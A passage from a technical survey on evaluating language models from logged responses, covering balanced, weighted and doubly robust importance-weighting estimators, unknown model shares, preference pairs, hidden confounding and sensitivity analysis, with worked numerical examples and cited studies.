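Discarding data can lower the variance of both estimators. Agarwal and colleagues give an example with two equally common prompts, each with a good response worth 10 and a bad one worth 1. The target policy gives the good response 80% of the time, and the two logging policies give it 20% and 90% of the time. With one record from each logging policy, the variance is 64.27 for naive IPS and 12.43 for balanced IPS. Dropping the record from the 20% policy reduces the variance to 4.27 for both.

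Weighted IPS makes this adjustment by degrees. It computes a separate IPS estimate $\hat V_k$ from each model's responses and combines them:

$$\hat V_{\text{weighted}} = \sum_k \lambda_k \hat V_k, \qquad \lambda_k \propto \frac{n_k}{\sigma_k^2}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of responses from model $k$, and $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of a single weighted reward among them. In the example, the 20% policy gets a weight of 0.02, the other gets 0.98, and the variance is 4.19.

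Whether balanced or weighted IPS has lower variance depends on what raters like. The table shows the variance per response of both estimators for the models in the earlier example, with exactly half the log from each model.

| Estimator | Raters score every response 1 | Raters score A 1 and B 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive IPS | 1.78 | 1.14 |
| Balanced IPS | 0 | 0.09 |
| Weighted IPS | 1.78 | 0.05 |

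When only A earns a reward, model 1's responses give a very precise estimate because nearly all of them are A, with a weight of 0.56. Weighted IPS therefore relies on them almost entirely. When every response earns 1, the two models' naive estimates are equally noisy, so favoring one model would not make the weighted IPS estimate more precise.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that neither weighted nor balanced IPS was always better, using three classification datasets where each policy was a classifier choosing a set of labels. They trained the target policy on 35% of the available training data, one logging policy on 30%, and the other on 2% to 20%. Weighted IPS did better when the two logging policies differed greatly, and balanced IPS did better when they were similar.

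The variances $\sigma_k^2$ must be estimated from the log. In these experiments, a few hundred records were enough for weighted IPS to perform about as well as with the true variances. But the method can fail badly when important responses are rare. Suppose raters like only A and the log has 20 responses from model 2. There is about a 12% chance that none of the 20 is A, in which case the estimate from model 2's responses is 0 and its estimated variance is also 0. Weighted IPS would then put all its weight on model 2 and report a value of 0 instead of 0.5. Long responses carry the same risk, because a model's estimate looks precise when its log contains no response with a large importance weight.

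Lai, Zou and Song (2020), in *Optimal Mixture Weights for Off-Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, extend weighted IPS to self-normalized and doubly robust estimates and to sequences of decisions. They use half the data to estimate the variances and the other half to estimate the value. In a simulated recommender system with five logging policies, this lowered the error for most of their estimators. With only one logging policy, it raised the error because there were no policies to weight against each other and only half the data was left to estimate the value.

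### The lowest possible variance

Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, resolve the choice between balanced and weighted IPS by finding an estimator that is at least as precise as both. They assume that each logging policy supplies a fixed number of records and that all of them receive the same kind of prompts. They then consider every unbiased estimator that combines importance weights, which may depend on the author, with a prediction of the reward. The lowest possible variance with $n$ records is $V^*/n$, where

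$$V^* = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{mix}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{2}\sigma^2(x,y)\right] + \text{Var}_x\bigl[v(x)\bigr]$$

The first term comes from disagreement among raters about the same response, $\sigma^2(x,y)$. The second comes from differences between prompts in the target's expected reward, $v(x)$. Both terms are zero in the two-model example and in Agarwal and colleagues' example, so a perfect estimator would have no error in either example.

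The estimator that reaches this minimum is doubly robust. It has the mixture probability in the denominator and uses the true average reward of each response as its reward model. An estimated reward model works equally well in large samples if it converges to the truth. Kallus and colleagues also prove that neither knowing which model wrote each response nor knowing the logging policies lowers the minimum.

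Fixing the number of records from each model does help when the reward model is imperfect. In the table above, balanced IPS has a variance of 0.09 per response when only A earns a reward. If a coin toss had decided which model answered each prompt, the variance would be 0.25, because the number of responses from each model would vary by chance. Kallus and colleagues therefore fit the reward model by minimizing the variance within each model's records instead of the variance of the pooled data. This reduced the error by up to 45% on two handwritten-digit datasets.

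Huh and Seo (2026), in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, get part of the benefit without a reward model. They add a correction to balanced IPS that averages zero:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_i \mid x_i)}\,r_i + \sum_k c_k\left(1 - \frac{\pi_k(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_i \mid x_i)}\right)\right]$$

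The coefficients $c_k$ solve a small system of linear equations, which is estimated by cross-fitting. When only A earns a reward in the two-model example, the best coefficients are 0.5625 for model 1 and −0.0625 for model 2. Each A then contributes 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and each B contributes 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the estimate is exact for any log. In large samples and with known propensities, this estimator is at least as precise as naive, balanced and weighted IPS.

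The experiments used four classification datasets and several sets of logging policies. In the main design, one policy followed the target policy 95% of the time and otherwise chose at random, and the other followed it 5% of the time. The table shows the standard deviation of each estimator on one of the handwritten-digit datasets, with known propensities.

| Estimator | 10 times more data from the 5% policy | Equal amounts | 10 times more data from the 95% policy |
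|---|---|---|---|
| Naive IPS | 0.037 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Balanced IPS | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Weighted IPS | 0.015 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Huh and Seo's estimator | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Doubly robust with mixture weights | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

Across all designs, Huh and Seo's estimator had a lower error than the three simpler ones in all 276 comparisons with known propensities and in 262 of 276 with estimated ones.

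These gains may not carry over to long text. The classification tasks had between 6 and 26 possible actions, and every logging policy could choose any of them. If two language models have distinct styles, the ratio $\pi_k/\pi_{\text{mix}}$ is close to $1/\alpha_k$ for responses that model $k$ wrote and close to 0 for the rest. The correction then adds up to almost zero over the whole log, which leaves plain balanced IPS. The method is more promising for short answers, or for models similar enough to write the same responses.

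### When the authors or shares are unknown

The mixture probability does not depend on which model generated a particular response, so an analyst can use balanced IPS on a log without model names. The analyst must still be able to re-score every response with every model in the pool, and must know each model's share of the log and whether those shares vary by prompt.

Model names are still useful if some of the models are closed. In UltraFeedback, where the collectors drew models at random, an analyst could use the names to drop the responses from commercial systems. The remaining responses follow the mixture of the open models, with the shares rescaled to sum to 1. The log is then smaller and lacks the responses that only the commercial systems were likely to produce.

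Assuming the wrong shares biases the estimate. Suppose model 1 wrote 80% of the log in the two-model example, but the analyst assumes it wrote 50%. Raters score A 1 and B 0, so the target's value is 0.5. A makes up 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the log. The analyst believes the mixture gives A half the time, as the target does, so every weight is 1 and the estimate is 0.74. SNIPS gives the same answer because the weights are equal. With the correct shares, each A would have a weight of 0.5/0.74 ≈ 0.68, and the estimate would average 0.5.

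This error does not compound over tokens. The ratio of the true to the assumed mixture probability always lies between the smallest and largest ratios of true to assumed shares, here 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If rewards are never negative, the average estimate is therefore between 0.4 and 1.6 times the true value, regardless of response length.

An analyst can also estimate the shares without any model names, by choosing those that maximize

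$$\sum_i \log \sum_k \alpha_k\,\pi_k(y_i \mid x_i)$$

In the example, 74% of the responses are A's, so $0.9\alpha_1 + 0.1(1-\alpha_1) = 0.74$, which gives $\alpha_1 = 0.8$. With 20,000 responses, the estimate would usually be within one percentage point of the true share. The method fails only if the models are so alike that different shares would produce the same log, in which case the shares hardly affect the weights.

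Shares often vary by prompt, for example when users choose a model to suit the task. The mixture probability must then use the shares for each kind of prompt, $\alpha_k(x)$.

Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and model 1 answers 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones, for an overall share of 50%. If raters like A on easy prompts and nothing on hard ones, and the target gives A on half the easy prompts, its value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An analyst who uses the overall share gives every response a weight of 1. Because 74% of the pooled responses to easy prompts are A, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.37. Using separate shares for easy and hard prompts would remove the bias.

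Naive IPS is unbiased here without any shares, because each weight compares the target with the one model that answered that prompt. Weighted IPS is biased because it would give model 1's responses about 89% of the total weight. Most of those responses are answers to easy prompts, so its estimate would also be about 0.37.

When the log has model names, an analyst can train a classifier to predict the model from the prompt and use its probabilities as each model's share. This is much easier than estimating the probability of a text, and the analyst can check calibration because the same few names recur throughout the log. The classifier cannot correct for unlogged factors that influenced the choice of model.

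### Estimating the mixture directly

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Infinite-horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, fit one policy to the pooled log. Their method does not require the author of each record, the individual policies or even the number of policies. It was designed for long control tasks, in which different policies reach different situations. Let $d_j(s)$ be how often policy $j$ reaches situation $s$. The mixture's probability of taking action $a$ there is

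$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = \sum_j \frac{\alpha_j\,d_j(s)}{\sum_l \alpha_l\,d_l(s)}\;\pi_j(a \mid s)$$

The fraction is policy $j$'s share of the records from that situation. This formula for shares that vary by prompt also applies within a response. When a language model chooses the next token, the situation is the prompt and the text so far, and the fraction is the probability, given that text, that model $j$ wrote it.

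An analyst should compute each model's probability for the complete response, then average these probabilities, weighting each model by its share of the log. Averaging next-token probabilities with fixed shares gives the wrong mixture. Suppose model 1 writes the token "a" with probability 0.9 at every step and model 2 with probability 0.1, and each wrote half the log. The probability of ten a's in a row is $0.5 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.1^{10} \approx 0.17$. Averaging at each step gives $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$, about 180 times too low. The error arises because model 1 is almost certainly the author after a few a's, but fixed shares still give it a weight of 0.5.

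A single language model fine-tuned on the pooled log can learn the shifting shares if it can distinguish the source models' styles from a response's opening words. This approach is the natural equivalent for text of Chen and colleagues' method, and it has the weaknesses of any fitted propensity model.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi, two other tasks with discrete choices and a pendulum. Fitting the pooled records gave a lower error than fitting each policy's records separately and averaging the results equally, and a lower error than combining separate estimates with balanced weights. Chen and colleagues also prove that in large samples a fitted mixture corrects for the frequency of situations at least as accurately as the true mixture, provided the fitted model can represent that mixture. This is another case of the paradox in which estimated probabilities work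 better than true ones, and it too depends on situations that recur.

### Identifying authors from their style

Another approach to an unlabelled log is to work out which model produced each response. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of several models to the same prompts, trained a classifier to identify the source model, and tested it on held-out responses.

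| Candidates | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 | 97.1% | 20% |
| Four open models of similar size from different developers | 96.3% | 25% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 | 59.8% | 25% |
| One model at five temperatures | 37.9% | 20% |

The classifier was correct about half the time from the first token alone, so some of the evidence appears very early in a response. After training on responses to the mostly synthetic prompts in UltraChat, the classifier for the four open models also worked on new kinds of prompts, with 89.9% accuracy on LMSYS-Chat-1M and 92.4% on WildChat.

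The test was easier than a real log in that every response came from one of a few known candidates. To train such a classifier for an unlabelled log, an analyst needs a list of candidate models and a way to generate text from each. The classifier also had low accuracy on temperatures, so identifying the model would still leave the sampling settings uncertain.

Treating the classifier's best guess as fact can also bias the estimate. In the two-model example with equal shares, the best guess is that model 1 wrote every A and model 2 wrote every B, which is right 90% of the time. Every weight is then 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, so if raters score every response 1, naive IPS gives 0.56 instead of 1. The classifier picks the model most likely to write the response, which makes the propensity too high and the weight too low. SNIPS corrects this case only because the error is the same for A and B.

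Using the classifier's probabilities avoids the problem, because averaging the naive weights over the possible authors gives the balanced weight. If the analyst can re-score every model in the pool, Bayes' rule gives those probabilities directly and there is no need for a classifier. A classifier is more useful when only some of the models are open. For any open model $k$,

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_k(y \mid x)} \cdot \frac{P(k \mid x, y)}{\alpha_k}$$

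where $P(k \mid x,y)$ is the probability that model $k$ wrote the response. In principle, one open model is therefore enough to compute balanced weights for the whole pool. In practice, the result is unreliable for responses that model $k$ almost certainly did not write. Whether the classifier gives such a response a probability of 0.001 or 0.0001 makes no difference to its accuracy but changes the weight tenfold.

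### Preference pairs

Preference pairs need separate treatment, because the choice of one response's author can restrict who wrote the other. The standard IPS formula for pairs, as Xu and colleagues state it, estimates the target's win rate against the logging policy:

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,w(y_1)\,z + w(y_2)\,(1 - z)\,\bigr]$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the rater prefers $y_1$ and 0 if $y_2$. The formula assumes both responses are independent draws from the same policy. Papers on training often describe mixed data this way. For example, *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) represents pairs from "a variety of sources" with one behavior policy.

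Suppose instead that every pair sets model 1 against model 2, as in the Olmo 3 mix that pairs two Qwen models. Raters prefer model 1's response 80% of the time, and the two models never write the same text. The target is model 1 itself. Each model wrote half the responses, so independent draws from the mixture would produce different pairs from those in the log:

| Pair | Independent draws | Actual log | Model 1's win rate |
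|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 1 | 25% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Model 1 against model 2 | 50% | 100% | 0.8 |
| Model 2 against model 2 | 25% | 0% | – |

Half of the mixture's responses come from model 1 and half from model 2, so model 1's true win rate against the mixture is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. The formula gives model 1's responses a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and model 2's a weight of 0. Model 1 wins 80% of the pairs, so the formula returns ½ × 2 × 0.8 = 0.80, which is model 1's win rate against model 2 alone. Every propensity in the calculation is correct, and more data would not remove the error.

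If the log has model names, the remedy is to estimate a separate win rate against each opponent. The analyst takes the $n_j$ pairs in which model $j$ wrote one of the responses, treats that response as the opponent and the other as the candidate, and computes

$$\hat V_{\text{against } j} = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_k \alpha_{k \mid j}\,\pi_k(y_i \mid x_i)}\;z_i$$

where $y_i$ is the candidate, $z_i$ is 1 if it won, and $\alpha_{k \mid j}$ is the share of model $j$'s pairs in which model $k$ wrote the candidate. If the site or developer paired models differently for different prompts, these shares must vary by prompt too. The analyst can report the win rates separately or average them using whatever mix of opponents is of interest.

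In the example, model 1's estimated win rate against model 2 is 0.80. The log has no comparisons of model 1 with itself, but if ties count as half a win, any model's expected win rate against itself is exactly 0.50. Averaging the two gives the correct value, 0.65. This works only because the target is one of the logged models. For a new model that writes much like model 1, we can use the log to estimate how often it would beat model 2, but not how often it would beat model 1.

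Without model names, an analyst who knows how the models were paired can use the joint probability of the two responses. With random order, the log's probability of the pair $(y, y')$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\pi_1(y \mid x)\,\pi_2(y' \mid x) + \pi_2(y \mid x)\,\pi_1(y' \mid x)\bigr]$$

and the numerator is the target's probability of $y$ times the chosen opponent's probability of $y'$. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also weights pairs by a ratio of joint probabilities, although its purpose is to retrain a reward model as the policy changes.

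The error from assuming independence shrinks as the pool grows. Suppose the pool has 17 equally common models and no model is compared with itself. A model that wins 80% of its comparisons with the others has a true win rate of 0.78 against the mixture, but the standard formula gives 0.80.

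## What if the choice of model depended on something the log does not record?

The methods so far work out a missing propensity from the prompt and the response, by re-scoring, estimating shares or fitting a model. This doesn't work when there is confounding, meaning that people choose a model for reasons that also affect how they rate it, and the log does not record those reasons. No probability calculated from the log is then the right one, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

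Suppose a chat product lets each user pick between a strong model and a weak one. Half the users are demanding and half are easygoing. Both groups ask the same questions, and the log doesn't record which group a user belongs to. Demanding users pick the strong model 80% of the time, and easygoing users pick it 20% of the time. As in the frozen-rice example, response A is short and response B is detailed. The strong model writes B 90% of the time, and the weak model writes it 10% of the time. Easygoing users rate A 0.8 and B 0.9. Demanding users rate each response 0.3 lower.

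| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| True value over all users | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average rating in the log | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| IPS with the exact probability of model choice given the prompt | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Average logged rating of each text, weighted by how often the model writes it | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| IPS with the exact probability of model choice for each kind of user | 0.74 | 0.66 |

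The weak model looks better in the log because 80% of the strong model's ratings come from demanding users. Knowing the exact probability of model choice given the prompt doesn't correct this, because that probability is 50% for both models, so every rating gets a weight of 2 and the averages stay the same. The correct weights for the strong model's ratings are 1.25 for demanding users and 5 for easygoing ones, but the log doesn't record which type of user gave each rating.

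The problem would not arise if a program had chosen the model from the prompt alone. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) train such a program, called a router, on logs where only one model answered each query. They estimate the probability of each model from the query and use a doubly robust estimator to predict how the other models would have done. They assume that nothing outside the recorded query affects both the choice of model and the result. That is reasonable if an earlier router chose the model by reading the query, but doubtful if users picked from a menu. In *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) call it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough for this kind of assumption to hold.

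Users' goals can also affect which prompts they write. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, simulated this with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, using added labels that score each pair by the other goal. They trained reward models on the responses and the rater's goal. When each goal appeared with only one type of prompt in training, accuracy on the opposite combinations was just below 55%, little better than guessing. Accuracy rose when the training data mixed the combinations.

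### Does the response text help?

A reward model trained on the whole log learns the average rating of each text. In the example, those averages are wrong too:

| | Copies by the strong model | Copies by the weak model | All copies in the log | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Response B | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Most copies of B come from the strong model, and so from demanding users. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) make the general point in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that conditioning on the prompt and response does not remove this kind of self-selection. Balanced IPS has the same bias, giving 0.68 and 0.72 with exact text probabilities.

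The table also suggests a remedy. Each model serves half the users, and the plain average of the first two columns is exactly the true average. In general, if $\alpha_k(x)$ is model $k$'s share of the responses to prompt $x$, the true average rating of response $y$ is

$$r^*(x,y) = \sum_k \alpha_k(x)\;\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid x, y, \text{model } k\,]$$

Causal inference textbooks call this the front-door adjustment. It works if the hidden factor affects which model answers but not what that model writes, and if users judge only the text. Among users of the same model, random sampling determines who receives A and who receives B, as in a small experiment. Naive IPS makes the same correction and averages 0.74 and 0.66, so it is unbiased here, as it was when the models' shares varied by prompt.

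The remedy works only when different models write the same text, but long responses almost never repeat, so one of the first two columns is empty in every row. Jin and Syrgkanis state that identification, meaning recovery of the true values from unlimited data, is impossible without randomization. Under their own assumptions, this claim is too strong for short answers that every model can give, but it is fair for long text.

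### Combining an experiment with replay

Jin and Syrgkanis propose a design for this situation. Their causal graph has five variables: the stored context (the prompt and anything else the model saw), the user's unrecorded state, the chosen model, the response and the rating. The user's state affects both the choice of model and the rating, but has no direct effect on the response. The model affects the rating only through the response.

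The design uses three sources of data:

- The usage log is large, but users chose the models themselves.
- In a randomized experiment, a program assigns the model and people rate the response. Such experiments are usually small because overriding people's choices is disruptive.
- Replay runs each candidate model on stored prompts. It produces responses without human ratings.

The argument requires five assumptions:

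1. The experiment assigns models at random.
2. Replay produces responses with the same probabilities as real use, and each of them could also have appeared in the experiment. A hidden system prompt or a silent update could break this.
3. A given user would rate a given response the same way in the log, in the experiment and after a change of model.
4. Once the context and model are fixed, the user's unrecorded state does not affect the response.
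5. The experiment's prompts come from the population the evaluator cares about.

Let $r^*(x,y)$ now be the average rating of response $y$ to prompt $x$ in the experiment. By the first and fourth assumptions, the people who rate any given response there are a representative sample of the users who send that prompt. The program chose the model without regard to them, and their state did not influence the text. The third assumption lets the evaluator use the same averages outside the experiment. By the second, replay shows how often each model writes each response, so the value of model $k$ on prompt $x$ is

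$$q(x,k) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_k(\cdot \mid x)}\bigl[\,r^*(x,y)\,\bigr]$$

By the fifth assumption, averaging this over the experiment's prompts gives the policy value without using the usage log. In the example, the average ratings in an experiment would be 0.65 for A and 0.75 for B. Replay would show that the strong model writes B 90% of the time, so its value is 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.74.

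The average of a model's own ratings in the experiment is already an unbiased estimate of its value. Replay makes better use of the ratings, because the rating of a response informs the estimate for every model that writes that response. The theorem covers only models in the experiment, but the same reasoning extends to a new model if the experiment could have produced all of its responses.

Chatbot Arena already assigns models at random in its anonymous battles, so a visitor's hidden preferences cannot affect which models answer. The fifth assumption is harder to meet, because Arena visitors may ask different questions than a company's customers do.

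### What the log can add

When experimental ratings are scarce, an evaluator needs a reward model to predict $r^*$ for responses nobody rated. The log can help fit this model. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six ways of doing this, all using linear models, and test them on news summaries.

| Method | How it fits the reward model | Average rank | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI | Fits logged and experimental ratings together | 2.04 | 4.8% |
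| Log only | Fits logged ratings and ignores confounding | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | Fits experimental ratings | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | Starts from the log-only model and subtracts a correction fitted to its errors in the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | Starts from the log-only model and fits its remaining errors in both sources together | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Representation | Uses auxiliary information from the log to reduce each text to a few features, then fits experimental ratings to them | 5.62 | 77.6% |

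CVCI stands for cross-validated causal inference. It minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,(\text{error on the experiment}) + \lambda\,(\text{error on the log})$$

and chooses $\lambda$ by testing how well the fit predicts the average ratings of models left out of the experimental data. The grounded method has a theoretical guarantee: with unlimited data, its correction can't make the log-only model worse. With a small experiment, the correction itself can be noisy.

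The summarization benchmark stored one summary of each of 48 articles from each of 20 summarization systems. A language model scored the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four simulated types of user weighted those scores differently. Each method recommended a system for every test article. A method's regret is the difference in reward between the best stored summary and the one from the recommended system. Jin and Syrgkanis ran 48 settings with 30 random seeds each, varying the strength of confounding, the size of the log (2,000 or 20,000 ratings), the size of the experiment (20 or 200) and the definition of the reward. The table's last column shows how much higher each method's regret was, on average, than that of the best method in each setting.

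CVCI ranked among the top three methods in 43 of the 48 settings. But the log-only model came second overall even though it doesn't correct for confounding, so the simulated confounding was evidently too mild to spoil most recommendations. Differences between the leading methods are also hard to distinguish from chance. The experiment-only method doesn't use the log, so the log's size shouldn't affect its regret. Yet with 20 experimental ratings, its regret was 0.0170 in the small-log runs and 0.0140 in the large-log runs, a gap as large as many of those between methods.

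The definition of the reward also affected which method did better. With a reward that rose steeply only for nearly perfect summaries, the experiment-only method had a regret of 0.038, compared with 0.042 for CVCI. The coding benchmark allowed a closer test, using stored patches for real software issues. Its reward combined whether a patch fixed the issue with the patch's size, locality and focus on the issue. The representation method had 0.0039 less regret than the better of the log-only model and CVCI when the reward ignored whether the patch fixed the issue, but 0.0415 more when the fix had its full weight. Its regret was higher in the second case because its features carried little information about whether a patch worked.

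Regret measures recommendations for individual articles. Jin and Syrgkanis also compared how well the direct method and DR estimate the average value of each system, using a log of 20,000 ratings and experiments of 100, 200 and 800. The table shows the root-mean-square error averaged over the three experiment sizes.

| Reward model | Direct method | DR |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.0479 | 0.0393 |
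| CVCI | 0.0479 | 0.0540 |
| Representation | 0.0201 | 0.0560 |
| Experiment only | 0.0835 | 0.1607 |

DR uses the experiment to correct some of the log-only model's bias, but an experiment with 100 ratings has only about five per system, so the correction is noisy. This noise nearly doubled the experiment-only model's error. Larger experiments helped, and with 800 ratings DR reduced the log-only model's error to 0.0310. The representation method had the lowest error here although its recommendations were the worst, so regret is a poor basis for choosing a method to estimate a policy's value.

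In both benchmarks, Jin and Syrgkanis simulated the log and the experiment by resampling the stored outputs under artificial rules for who uses which model. This guaranteed that the assumptions about random assignment and consistent ratings held, so the results can't show how often they hold in a deployed product.

Multi-turn conversations usually break the fourth assumption. After a poor first answer, a demanding user may send a sharper follow-up than an easygoing one, which changes what the model writes next. Replaying the log can't show what follow-up the same user would have sent a different model.

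### Bounding the answer without an experiment

If an experiment isn't possible, an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong the hidden confounding would have to be to change the conclusion. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) traces the first formal example to a 1959 paper on smoking by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Cornfield's team calculated that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which seemed unlikely.

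Zhao and colleagues use the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that a user with prompt $x$ chooses a given model, and $e(x,u)$ the same probability for users with hidden state $u$. The analyst assumes that the hidden state changes the odds of that choice by at most a factor $\Lambda$:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{e(x,u)\,/\,(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)\,/\,(1-e(x))} \le \Lambda$$

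In the example, the odds of choosing the strong model are 1 overall, 4 for demanding users and 1/4 for easygoing ones, so $\Lambda = 4$. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) applies the sensitivity model to policies that choose among several actions. If the weight calculated from the recorded data is $W = 1/e(x)$, the correct weight lies between $1 + (W-1)/\Lambda$ and $1 + \Lambda(W-1)$. With $W = 2$ and $\Lambda = 4$, the range is 1.25 to 5.

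The analyst then finds the highest and lowest self-normalized averages possible with weights in this range. Giving high ratings the largest weight and low ratings the smallest produces the highest average.

| Largest change in the odds, $\Lambda$ | Strong model's value | Weak model's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.62 to 0.69 | 0.71 to 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.61 to 0.74 | 0.66 to 0.79 |

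The ranges start to overlap at a $\Lambda$ of about 2.3. *Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies* (2025) calls such a threshold the sensitivity value. A hidden factor that doubled the odds would not be enough to overturn the weak model's apparent lead, but the one in this example is. The true values, 0.74 and 0.66, are at the ends of the last ranges because this hidden factor biases the estimates as much as $\Lambda = 4$ allows.

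These ranges reflect only confounding. To include sampling error, Zhao and colleagues resample the records many times and recompute both ends each time.

Their ranges can be wider than necessary because the method considers weights that contradict the recorded data, as Dorn and Guo (2021) point out in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*. For example, the weights may imply that a model answered a third of the easy prompts and two thirds of the hard ones, when it answered half of each in the log. Dorn and Guo prove that adding one constraint, based on a quantile of the ratings for each prompt, gives the narrowest valid range. In their example with $\Lambda = 2$, the older range would be at least twice as wide as necessary if prompts explained three quarters of the variation in ratings.

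The analyst cannot determine $\Lambda$ from the log and has to judge which values are plausible. Kallus and Zhou describe leaving out a recorded variable, such as the language of the prompt, to see how much the odds of choosing each model change. The analyst can then ask whether a hidden factor could change the odds as much. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) instead sets $\Lambda$ by comparison with bounds from another method. For a language model, a small randomized experiment could provide that comparison.

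A single limit $\Lambda$ for everyone can be unrealistic. If some employees are allowed to use only one model, their probability of choosing it is 1, and no finite $\Lambda$ is large enough. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) proposes a version that allows such cases for part of the population.

Long responses don't widen the ranges if the hidden factor acts only through the choice of model, because errors in the models' shares don't compound over tokens. The ranges can widen when users choose a model repeatedly. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) applies the odds limit to every step of a sequence. If users in the example chose a model again at each of five turns, the correct weight could be anywhere from about a tenth of the calculated weight to 98 times that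 weight.

Frauen and colleagues write that adapting sensitivity analysis to the evaluation of language models "remains largely open".

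## When does a doubly robust estimator rescue a wrong logging policy?

Even if the log records everything that influenced both the choice of model and the ratings, the analyst's propensities or reward model may still be wrong. The doubly robust (DR) estimator uses both, so its bias depends on how the two errors combine. As before, let $\rho$ be the ratio of the true propensity to the one the analyst uses. For one prompt, the DR estimate averages

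$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\hat r(x,y) + \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\rho(x,y)\,\bigl(r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y)\bigr)$$

Subtracting the target's true value and averaging over prompts gives

$$\text{Bias} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Bigl[\bigl(\rho(x,y) - 1\bigr)\bigl(r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The bias of IPS has the same form, but with the whole rating in place of the reward model's error. If the reward model is usually within 0.1 of the true rating, the doubly robust estimator therefore multiplies the error in the propensities by a much smaller number than IPS does.

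The estimator is called doubly robust because its bias is zero if either the propensities or the reward model is right for every response. The bias is also zero if the propensities are right for some responses and the reward model is right for the rest.

If the reward model is perfect, the direct method is also correct and needs no propensities, so DR only adds noise. Comparing the two methods is more useful when the reward model and the propensity model are both wrong. On a single response, the direct method is off by $\hat r - r$, and DR multiplies the size of that error by $|\rho - 1|$. DR therefore reduces the error if the analyst's propensity is more than half the true one, and increases it if it is less than half.

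In the frozen-rice example, the true propensities of A and B are 0.8 and 0.2, and the target's value is 0.70. The table shows each estimator's result in a large log for three sets of propensities. The last column divides the correction by the average weight, as SNIPS does.

| Propensities used for A and B | Direct method | IPS | SNIPS | DR | DR with self-normalized correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
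| 0.80 and 0.20 (true) | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.56 | 2.29 | 0.84 | 1.25 | 0.81 |

In the last row, the propensity of B is four times too low, and DR is much worse than the direct method it is supposed to correct. Errors this large can easily occur in long responses. If every token's propensity is 1% too low, $\rho$ is about 7.3 for a 200-token response, so DR multiplies the reward model's error by about 6.3 and reverses its sign.

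### Cross-fitting and the product of errors

Fitted models are rarely exactly right, but they may improve as the log grows. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) limits the bias to the product of two typical errors:

$$|\text{Bias}| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[(\rho - 1)^2\bigr]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[(r - \hat r)^2\bigr]}$$

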